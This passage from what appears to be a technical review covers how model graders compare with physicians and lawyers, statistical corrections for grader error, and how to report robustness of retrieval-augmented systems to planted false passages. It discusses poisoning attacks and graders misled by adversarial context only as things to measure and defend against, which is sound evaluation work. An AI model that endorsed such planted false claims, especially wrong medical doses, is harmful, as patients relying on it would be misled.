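Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain how the scoring works. Each criterion carries points, which are positive for desirable content and negative for errors or risks. The score for one conversation is

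score = total points of the criteria met / total positive points available.

A system's overall score is the average across conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A rubric for the scurvy question might give 7 points for naming a lack of vitamin C as the cause, 3 points for recommending a source of vitamin C, and −8 points for blaming vitamin D. An answer that meets both positive criteria and avoids the error scores 10/10, or 1. An answer that blames vitamin D but recommends oranges scores (3 − 8)/10, or −0.5.

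### How far doctors agree with each other

If doctors disagree about an answer, a grader can't match all of them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each item, usually two physicians judged whether an answer met one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 items. Because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is a little under 0.4.

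This disagreement limits what a comparison with physicians can show. Suppose each physician gives the right verdict 87% of the time and their errors are independent. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, of the time. A grader as accurate as a physician would also agree with a physician 77% of the time. A perfect grader would reach only 87%, because the physician is wrong the other 13% of the time. This assumes that every item has a right verdict, which may not be true.

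Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explain 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria explain 15.8%, and the other 81.8% is specific to the item or random. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information and ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Testers could therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller scenarios, but only a little, because missing information and ambiguous wording explain about 3% of the variation.

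### Graders compared with doctors

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that model graders often had moderate to strong agreement with experts, but that agreement varied substantially between tasks. The studies of rubric grading mostly use macro F1 to measure agreement, which is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". A grader that marked every HealthBench criterion as met would agree with 77% of the physicians' judgements, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

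The table shows how closely physicians agreed with each other and how closely graders agreed with physicians.

| Study | Verdicts compared | Physicians with each other | Grader with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench's own check | 60,896 judgements | About the same as the grader | 0.709 (GPT-4.1) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 82,500 per physician group | 0.772 | 0.759 (GPT-5.1), 0.826 (trained Qwen3-8B) |
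| Hisada and colleagues | 997 | 0.756 | 0.795 to 0.851 (nine graders) |
| Yan and colleagues | 292 | 0.89 | 0.76 (GPT-4.1) |

The HealthBench figure of 0.709 comes from Borgohain and Mariathas. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.79 for the same grader, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.

In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison. Two groups of physicians, 135 in total, marked answers from 11 models to 250 Chinese medical cases, using 30 criteria per case. GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians almost as well as the two groups agreed with each other. But it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%, so it would score a system 14 to 17 points too low.

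After training on physicians' verdicts, Qwen3-8B, a small model, agreed with the physicians better than GPT-5.1 did. The test used answers from models that were not in the training data, but apparently on the same 250 cases, so its agreement on new cases could be lower.

Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and tested newer graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. Two physicians checked whether an answer met each criterion, and a review group that included physicians settled their disagreements. All nine grader configurations agreed with the final verdicts more closely than the two physicians agreed with each other.

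The best grader, Qwen3.8-27B, was about as close to the final verdicts as a typical physician, so these results don't show that the graders were better than the physicians. Its kappa of 0.70 corresponds to about 85% agreement here. The two physicians agreed with each other on 75.6% of the 911 verdicts they shared (kappa 0.51), and when they disagreed, the final verdict matched one of them. If the reviewers left the shared verdicts unchanged, the average physician matched the final verdict on 75.6% plus half of the other 24.4%, or 87.8%. This comparison somewhat favours the physicians, because their own marks helped determine the final verdicts.

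The same physicians revised the rubrics while they graded, so they may have understood the criteria better than an outside panel would. The researchers also chose the best of nine graders based on the same answers, so some of that grader's lead may be luck.

A grader that agrees well with physicians on individual criteria still makes errors when scoring a whole conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best grader's scores differed from the physicians' final scores by 0.144 on average. When the researchers graded the same answers twice against unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed.

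### Why separate criteria may help

To give one overall mark, a grader has to judge which parts of an answer matter and how much. With a specific criterion, such as "names a lack of vitamin C as the cause", the grader checks one fact, so the answer's length and style are less likely to affect the verdict.

Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, compared grading against a list of criteria with giving one overall mark. Their cases come from online medical communities where verified physicians reply to questions. A model turned each physician's advice into criteria, and GPT-4.1 graded answers against them. These rubric scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 (p = 0.07) for the overall marks. The overall marks were too high, and the grader that gave them failed to penalise some poor answers.

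The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The comparison used only 50 cases and two physicians, so the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 0.31 to 0.71 for the rubric grader and −0.02 to 0.50 for the other. The physicians also marked the answers using the same rubric as the rubric grader, while the other grader had to predict their scores without seeing it. A fairer test would also ask physicians for an overall judgement without the rubric.

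Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, provide better evidence for why specific criteria help. They took 490 pairs of answers to medical questions, each with one correct answer and one containing a false claim, and measured how often the correct answer got the higher score. Ties counted as half, so a result of 0.5 is no better than chance. With general criteria, the result depended heavily on the grading model. The graders differed less when the criteria named specific facts.

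The team then removed the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the result fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The remaining criteria often gave a correct and a false answer the same score.

Splitting the judgement into separate criteria doesn't help if they miss what matters to clinicians. DeLucia and colleagues tested whether graders could recognise incomplete answers to 108 questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, using 540 answers in which clinicians had marked the omissions. Graders using a model-written checklist for each question did no better than chance, scoring 0.50 to 0.51 on a similar scale. Two kinds of general rating scale did about as badly, at 0.49 to 0.56.

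Even when a grader and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the grader's was a missing warning about conditions such as preeclampsia. Agreement on the verdict can therefore overstate how well a grader identifies the clinician's concern. The graders were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a medical model of similar size to Llama, so stronger models might do better.

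### Errors that no criterion covers

The example rubric has no criterion about dose, so an answer to the scurvy question that recommends a vitamin C supplement at a hundred times the normal dose still gets full marks. The grader can miss this danger even when it applies every criterion correctly.

Farrow and colleagues had a model insert one error into finished answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests, then scored both versions with the original rubric. They used 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose or an unsupported extra diagnosis. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

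The two versions most often received the same score. On HealthBench, the original answer did only slightly better than chance (0.599, where 0.5 is chance). Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although reviewers strongly agreed that these errors mattered. Rubrics were more likely to cover a failure to send a patient to urgent care, because rubric writers can anticipate that mistake.

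Checking the answers' claims against web search results found many of the missed errors. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, this method selected 88.7% of the inserted errors as claims to check and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the inserted errors overall. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been right.

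Robustness testers have an advantage because they know which false claim is in the context and can write a negative criterion for it. But that criterion won't cover every consequence of the claim. If a false passage about a patient's kidney function leads a system to recommend the wrong dose, a criterion that checks only for the false claim could miss the dosing error.

A criterion can also be wrong. Hisada and colleagues found HealthBench criteria that deducted points for good first aid, and a pair in which one criterion gave 7 points for stopping a medicine and the other deducted 10 for stopping the same medicine. Other criteria were right in only one country. When a Brazilian chest-pain case was directly translated into Japanese, the rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers met that criterion, but 48 met it once the rubric required the Japanese number. High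 agreement between a grader and physicians who apply the same rubric can't reveal this kind of mistake.

### Two tests in law

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested answers to questions about South Korean fire-safety law. The researchers collected 876 questions that people had sent to the national fire agency, along with the agency's official answers. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the official one. To check the grader, two of the researchers marked answers that GPT-4o had itself written.

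| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, a kappa of about 0.74. It mostly erred by failing correct answers. It failed 15% of them, but passed only about 3% of the wrong ones. It put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%.

The grader wrongly passed some general answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the role of the Ministry of National Defense. It wrongly failed some answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. It also failed some that gave more detail than a short official answer, because it treated the additions as errors.

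These results show that model graders agree with careful readers, but not whether they agree with lawyers. The researchers argue that legal expertise wasn't necessary because they had the official answer and the relevant law, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88). This is plausible for checking whether two answers match, but less so for judging a legal argument that has no official answer.

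*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested that harder task using the qualifying examination for the Polish board that hears appeals about public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B took the examination, which has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part in which candidates get two hours to write a judgment on a case.

The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, which the official committee marked. Model graders often gave different marks from the committee. The researchers point out that each legal decision has to be right, so being right on average isn't enough.

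This comparison is closer to professional practice than the one on fire-safety law, but it covers only one sitting of one examination and written work from three models. That is too little evidence for the title's general verdict on model graders. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the models in the Polish study from 2025, so newer graders might do better on both tasks.

The different results probably have more to do with the tasks than with the two legal systems. A grader that compares a short answer with an official one has a clear standard. Grading a judgment is harder because it can cite the right law and still apply it badly to the facts, and two good judgments can give different reasons.

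### Would the agreement hold under attack?

None of these medical or legal comparisons checked the grader on answers that a system wrote under adversarial context. Farrow and colleagues came closest, but they inserted errors into finished answers. A false passage in the context could change the whole answer, so that the diagnosis, explanation and advice all fit the false claim. The fire-safety study also withheld legal documents from models to see whether they would abstain, but the models chose from numbered options in that part, so it didn't test the grader.

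A grader that agrees with experts on ordinary answers may agree with them less under attack, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are correct, it agrees with experts on 90% of them. If an attack reduces the share of correct answers to 30%, agreement falls to 77.5%, because the grader is less accurate on wrong answers and there are now more of them. For a grader that is more accurate on wrong answers than on correct ones, agreement would rise instead.

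Attacked answers may also be harder for experts to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 38.5% of items in the group with the lowest pass rates, but on only 1.9% in the group where nearly all verdicts were passes. Some of this difference follows from the pass rates themselves, since physicians who pass nearly every item can rarely disagree. But if an attack makes a system mix true and false claims, or hedge between them, more of its answers could be borderline.

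Misleading text in the conversation would also reach the grader, because the HealthBench grading prompt includes the conversation. To check whether this text affects the grader, physicians could apply the same rubric to answers to the same questions, given with and without the misleading text. Testers could then calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition.

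## How can a model-graded robustness score be corrected for the grader's errors?

A tester who knows how often a grader passes wrong answers and fails correct ones can calculate the true accuracy from its marks. The algebra is short, but the error rates are harder to get because people have to mark a sample of the answers and an attack may change the rates.

### The correction formula

Let t be the true accuracy, q1 the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it passes) and q0 its specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails). As in the earlier example of replacing a grader, the share of all answers that the grader passes is

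p = t·q1 + (1 − t)(1 − q0).

Collecting the terms in t gives p = t(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0), and therefore

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model graders.

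Suppose a grader has a sensitivity (q1) of 0.95 and a specificity (q0) of 0.90. If it passes 78% of one system's answers, that system's true accuracy is (0.78 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or 80%. If it passes 52.5% of another's, the true accuracy is 50%. The raw score is too low for the better system and too high for the worse one. The grader's errors cancel only at a true accuracy of (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is 67% here. At any other accuracy, the raw score lies between the true accuracy and 67%.

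### The effect on a robustness drop

If the grader's error rates are the same on clean and attacked answers, it shrinks the drop by a constant factor, as string matching does:

measured drop = true drop × (q0 + q1 − 1).

When true accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the grader in the example measures a drop of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255. Dividing 0.255 by 0.85 recovers the true drop of 0.30.

But the error rates may differ, since hedging and other changes in wording can make wrong answers harder for a grader to catch. The last column of the table shows the result if specificity falls to 0.70 on attacked answers.

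| | Clean | Attacked, specificity 0.90 | Attacked, specificity 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Correct answers that the grader passes | 0.760 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Wrong answers that the grader passes | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.780 | 0.525 | 0.625 |
| Measured drop | | 0.255 | 0.155 |

The measured drop is now about half the true drop of 0.30. Correcting with the clean error rates gives an accuracy under attack of 0.618 and a drop of 0.182, which is still far too small. Only the error rates for attacked answers give the right result, so the grader's error rates need to be estimated separately for clean and attacked answers. A test of a defence needs four sets of estimates, because the defence may change the answers in both conditions.

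Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, states the general rule that the error in a measured difference between two conditions equals the difference between the grader's net errors in those conditions. The net error is the share of answers the grader wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails. In the example, it is −0.02 on clean answers and +0.125 on attacked ones, so the measured drop is 0.145 too small. A grader accuracy figure pooled over both conditions can't show this error.

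Crayton's experiment is close to a robustness test. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. Each model then received a follow-up message that was meant either to make it reconsider or to put pressure on it, for example by expressing confidence in its knowledge. An automatic scorer combining fixed rules with a model grader marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. The scorer had a high F1 of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable responses, depending on the message.

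On 300 matched cases, expressing confidence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral message when measured with the scorer, but by only 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8) when measured with the reference labels. Those labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the experiment shows that two automatic methods can disagree about an effect, but not which one people would agree with.

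The wide range of error rates could also be due to chance, because the balanced sample had only 48 responses per message. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false alarms would take about 292 acceptable responses per message. If a tester labels 50 answers per condition and finds no significant difference in specificity, that is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

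### Calibration shared between models

Using the same error rates for several models saves labels but can give badly wrong results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, so the true accuracies were known exactly. The graders received each model's reasoning without its final choice or the reference answer, and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer.

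On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, error rates from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

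Correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting. The grader passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so Qwen's error rates were wrong for Gemma. Dividing by q0 + q1 − 1 (Youden's J) then magnified the mistake, because J was only 0.38 for Qwen. J was 0.09 for Gemma, meaning the grader was barely better than guessing, so using separate error rates gave an interval too wide to use. The method in the last row, explained in the next part of this section, gave the right direction but overestimated the gap.

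Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with an interval, before sharing calibration between them. Sharing is indefensible if J clearly differs between the models, and it may still mislead if the interval for the difference includes zero. On mathematics questions, that interval included zero and the two models were practically tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. When J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

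Fiedler compared models rather than clean and attacked answers, but the same algebra applies to any two groups of answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes the same issue in medicine, where a study that uses a language model to find side effects in patient records needs the model's error rate to be the same in the treated and untreated groups.

### Human labels and the interval

To estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity, people mark a calibration sample of answers that the grader also marks. Both estimates are uncertain, and so is the grader's pass rate on the test itself. Lee and colleagues combine these uncertainties in one variance:

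Var(t) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

Here n is the number of test answers, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration sample. The first term comes from the test and the other two from calibration. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable in small samples.

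One simulation used 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, with a grader sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. At most values of the true accuracy, ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never contained it.

In the robustness example, suppose the grader marks 1,000 answers per condition and people label another 200 per condition, chosen at random. About 40 of the labelled clean answers and 100 of the attacked ones will be wrong. If specificity falls to 0.70 under attack, the corrected drop is 0.30, with an interval from about 0.20 to 0.40. Grading unlimited further answers would narrow the interval only to about 0.21 to 0.39, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 400 human labels.

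A tester can sometimes get a narrower interval by changing the mix of correct and wrong answers in the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues show that the best ratio is approximately

m0/m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)].

The suggested first step is a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong answers to get rough error rates. In the example, the formula then gives a sample of 119 wrong and 81 correct answers for the attacked set, and 57 wrong and 143 correct for the clean set. The random samples are already close to these splits, so the gain here would be small.

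Testers also can't easily choose wrong answers before anyone has marked them. Using the grader's verdicts to find them distorts the estimated error rates. For example, if people label only answers that the grader failed, its sensitivity will appear to be zero. Selecting difficult answers causes a similar problem, since the grader probably does better on the rest. Such samples are useful for finding mistakes, but testers have to weight them to estimate error rates.

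An example from Lee and colleagues, in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 0.1, is too optimistic as a general guide. There, the grader passes 30% of answers and would pass 30% even if every answer were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval can extend only upwards. If the grader passed 50% of answers, their formula would give an interval about 0.21 wide with the same labels.

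### Is the grader worth using?

Human labels can also measure accuracy without a grader. In the example, the 400 labels alone give a drop of 0.30 ± 0.09, which is slightly more precise than the 0.30 ± 0.10 from the corrected grader scores.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a corrected grader with equal sensitivity and specificity does better only if both are above about 85%, even with unlimited graded answers. At 90%, the grader helps only when true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set of comparisons.

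Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes better use of the labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

t = p − average of (grader's mark − human mark),

where each mark is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the average is over the labelled sample. In the attacked condition, people would pass about 100 of the 200 labelled answers and the grader would pass 125. The grader is therefore 12.5 points too generous, and subtracting this from its score of 62.5% on the test gives 50%.

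PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

t = human pass rate + λ(grader's pass rate on the test − its pass rate on the labelled sample).

The estimate does not use the grader's scores when λ = 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ = 1. The tester chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor grader gets little weight. In the example, the best values are about 0.66 for clean answers and 0.58 for attacked ones.

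Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula. The next table applies their variance formulas to the example, with the two conditions treated as independent. Using the same questions in both conditions would usually narrow the intervals, if the calculation accounts for the pairing.

| Method | Estimated drop | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader scores | 0.155 | ± 0.04 |
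| Human labels alone | 0.30 | ± 0.09 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 0.30 | ± 0.10 |
| PPI | 0.30 | ± 0.08 |
| PPI++ | 0.30 | ± 0.07 |

The raw scores have the smallest margin but give the only wrong answer. PPI++ improves only modestly on human labels alone, even though it uses 2,000 additional graded answers.

PPI needs a labelled sample that represents the test. Suppose the grader's error rates were the same in both conditions and a tester used the clean sample to correct the attacked score. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give the correct score of 50%. PPI would give 54.5%, because the grader's score is 2 points too low on clean answers but 2.5 points too high on attacked ones. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations where the labelled sample had a different share of correct answers from the test. Testers can avoid this problem by labelling a random sample from each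 condition.

PPI can also correct scores that combine smaller judgements. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people label individual documents but the score is calculated for a whole query. Rubric scores for medical answers have a similar structure if doctors label individual criteria.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses PPI to correct nine common significance tests. In simulations, tests on raw grader scores reported too many false differences. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, this risk was highest when the grader agreed almost perfectly with people. For yes-or-no marks, a high Cohen's kappa didn't remove the risk, so the tests still need correcting when kappa is high.

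Arawjo's software needs at least 15 human labels to run the calculation, but that many may not be enough for a useful result. Arawjo suggests that a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its marks and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example, this figure falls from 0.67 on clean answers to 0.45 on attacked ones, so a grader that passes easily on clean answers may only just pass under attack.

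### Uncertain verdicts

Some graders can answer "uncertain", and many studies leave those answers out. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of when models that read images should decline to answer, drops unclear verdicts from the denominator on one of its benchmarks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also leaves them out, so it calculates different graders' accuracies on the same set of dialogues from 202, 208 and 225 judgements. One grader's abstentions were far from random, since 27 of the 28 were on three criteria.

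Leaving out uncertain verdicts is risky in a robustness test because an attack may produce more of them. Counting them all as wrong and then all as correct gives a lower and an upper bound on the score. For a drop, the bounds are

smallest drop = lower clean score − upper attacked score

largest drop = upper clean score − lower attacked score.

Suppose a grader passes 78 of 100 clean answers and marks 5 as uncertain, and passes 55 of 100 attacked answers and marks 15 as uncertain. Clean accuracy is then between 78% and 83%, and accuracy under attack is between 55% and 70%, so the drop is between 8 and 28 points. Leaving out the uncertain answers would give a single figure of 17 points and hide this range.

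The bounds can still support a clear conclusion. On HotpotQA with one false passage, Dahal and Xiong report 35 endorsements and 9 uncertain answers without a defence, and 11 endorsements and 10 uncertain answers with TrustRAG. If the definite verdicts are right, the defence prevented between 14 and 33 endorsements in 100, so endorsement fell however the uncertain answers are classified.

These bounds don't account for errors in the definite verdicts or for chance. If human labels are available, the tester can handle uncertain verdicts and grading errors together by counting every "uncertain" as a fail and estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity under that rule. The rule will usually lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and the correction accounts for both changes. The tester should fix the rule in advance and apply it to both the test and the labelled sample.

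If the human labels have more than two categories, such as correct, wrong and abstention, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table that gives the probability of each grader label for each human label. Inverting the table recovers the true share of items in each category. They simulated a grader that used the middle of a six-point scale too often. It put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that should have held 250, and the correction reduced this to about 265. The method needs enough labelled examples in every category, which can be hard to get if abstentions are rare.

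### Graders that abstain

A tester can accept only the verdicts in which the grader is confident, instead of correcting all of them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to do this with a limit on the error rate. The grader has no reference answer, and gives a verdict and an uncertainty score based on the probabilities it assigned to the possible verdicts. If the score is low enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it searches the web for the question, shows the grader the top three results and has it grade the answer again. If the grader is still too uncertain, it abstains and leaves the answer for a person.

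The method uses a labelled sample to decide how much uncertainty to allow. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted verdicts and calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate. It then chooses the thresholds that accept the most verdicts while keeping that limit below the tester's target. With a target of 5% and 95% confidence, the sample must contain at least 59 accepted verdicts, even if none is wrong.

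Strict targets leave most answers ungraded. Badshah and colleagues tested four small graders on two models' answers to four sets of factual questions. With a 5% target, no grader accepted more than 21% of the answers. With a 20% target, web search helped a lot. When Qwen3-8B graded its own answers to Google search questions, web search raised the share it accepted from 7% to 82%.

An error rate of 20% is high for a robustness test. Badshah and colleagues took the labels they treated as correct in their main results from another small model, which compared the answers with references, so their guarantee limits disagreement with that model rather than with people. The guarantee also holds strictly only for thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main method searches through many pairs of thresholds. They report a more cautious version that accounts for the search.

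The guarantee also requires the labelled sample to resemble the test, so thresholds set on clean answers may not control errors under attack. Nor does it establish how accurate the tested system is. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of its verdicts, at most 10% of those are wrong, and 50% of all answers get an accepted pass. Up to 8% of all answers could have the wrong verdict, and the 20% without an accepted verdict could be all right or all wrong, so true accuracy could be anywhere from 42% to 78%. People need to mark the remaining answers, or a random sample of them, to narrow that range.

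A majority vote among several graders cannot replace human labels, because graders often make the same errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns of agreement among graders to separate quality from shared influences, such as a preference for long answers. It needs no human labels and reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining graders. But one version assumes that the strongest pattern the graders share reflects quality, which could be false if an attack makes wrong answers persuasive to all of them. The researchers suggest using a small human-rated sample when this assumption is in doubt.

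### When the correction fails

A weak grader makes the Rogan–Gladen correction unstable. If q0 + q1 − 1 is 0.10, a one-point error in the measured score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score. In Fiedler's biology test, the interval for Gemma's own accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. PPI++ is more stable because it relies more on the human labels when the grader is weak, but the grader then adds little to the estimate.

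Having too few labels has a similar effect, especially when few of the labelled answers are wrong. If a grader catches 7 of 10 wrong answers, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. If its measured accuracy is 62.5% and its sensitivity is 95%, the corrected accuracy could then be anywhere from 6% to 61%. Crayton tried the correction with 48 labelled responses per message. For one comparison, the corrected effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative.

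None of these methods can correct errors in the human labels, because they only estimate the share of answers that the human experts would pass. Physicians, for example, often disagree about medical answers. If each expert is right 87% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, a true drop of 30 points appears as 22 points in the experts' marks, and even a perfect correction would report 22. Having several experts mark each answer and settle their disagreements reduces this error but leaves fewer labelled answers for the same cost.

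The labelled sample can also differ from the test in ways that are easy to miss. Selvam and Ghosh's graders flagged an error in about 85% of verdicts on answers that only repeated a planted claim, but in 67% of verdicts on mixed answers, which gave both the false claim and the true one. If a new attack raised the share of mixed answers among the wrong ones from 20% to 80%, specificity would fall from 81% to 70%, even if the grader's error rate on each type stayed the same. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, and a tester could do the same for mixed answers. That corrects only for differences the tester has thought of, so a new attack or defence needs a new random sample of labelled answers.

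## What should a robustness report for a high-stakes use contain?

Even an exact accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between answers that aren't correct. A medical system loses one mark whether it tells a patient to ask a pharmacist or recommends a fatal dose. Anyone deciding whether a hospital or law firm can rely on a system needs to know which kinds of answers it gave and how the testers classified them.

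### Five outcomes and their harm

A report can sort the answers into five outcomes and give each as a share of all questions:

- **Correct:** the answer commits to the right answer, even if it mentions the target in order to reject it.
- **Target endorsed:** the answer puts the planted wrong answer forward as true.
- **Otherwise wrong:** the answer commits to some other wrong answer.
- **Hedged:** the answer offers a right and a wrong option without choosing.
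- **Abstained:** the system declines to answer or says it cannot tell.

The report should count empty and cut-off replies separately and keep them in the denominator, because leaving them out can make a system look more robust than it is.

An example from Dahal and Xiong shows why "otherwise wrong" needs its own line. They asked which festival in Jharkhand is associated with cattle worship. The reference answer was "Sohrai" and the target was "Pongal", but the system answered "Govatsa Dwadashi". A targeted attack success rate doesn't count this mistake, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish it from a successful attack. Hedged answers need a separate line just as much, because the clean accuracy of the debating system Korn tested could change by 30 points depending on how those answers were counted.

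The table shows two invented systems, each tested on 100 medical questions with adversarial context.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 70 |
| Target endorsed | 4 | 22 |
| Otherwise wrong | 4 | 5 |
| Hedged | 6 | 2 |
| Abstained | 16 | 1 |
| Answers that could cause serious harm | 2 | 15 |

Both systems are 70% accurate under attack. When the context misleads them, system A mostly stops answering, while system B usually repeats the false claim and gives more than seven times as many dangerous answers.

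Experts have to fill in the last row, because it can't be worked out from the other rows. Endorsing a false claim about who discovered a drug harms nobody, but endorsing a false dose might kill someone. Abstentions can be harmful too, for example if a patient describes the signs of a stroke and the system's only answer is that its sources conflict. Even correct answers may contain dangerous extra advice, so experts should grade a sample of those too.

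The experts need a written scale, fixed before the test, and shouldn't know which system or condition produced an answer. Doctors often disagree about medical answers, so at least two should grade each answer, and the report should include how often they agreed. Without a published scale, readers can't compare harm rates between studies. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a review of 157 health studies, found formal safety evaluation in only 45. The measures in those 45 ranged from drug safety to sorting patients by suicide risk.

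A rare but catastrophic failure may matter more than many harmless ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs.

### Four matched conditions

A defence can stop some attacks and cause new errors elsewhere. To measure both effects, Dahal and Xiong save four answers to every question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned context and defence off or on. The question, target answer, model and method of generating text stay the same across all four.

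An answer is target-positive if the scoring rule finds the target in it. Under string matching, any mention of the target counts. The table shows how many of 100 HotpotQA answers were target-positive without and with the TrustRAG defence.

| Context | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One false passage | 60 | 60 |

Four quantities describe the change:

- **Prevented** is the share of questions on which the attacked answer is target-positive without the defence but not with it. Here it is 20%.
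- **Introduced** is the share on which the attacked answer becomes target-positive only with the defence. Here it is also 20%.
- **Net reduction** is prevented minus introduced, which is 0 points, with a 95% interval from −12 to 13.
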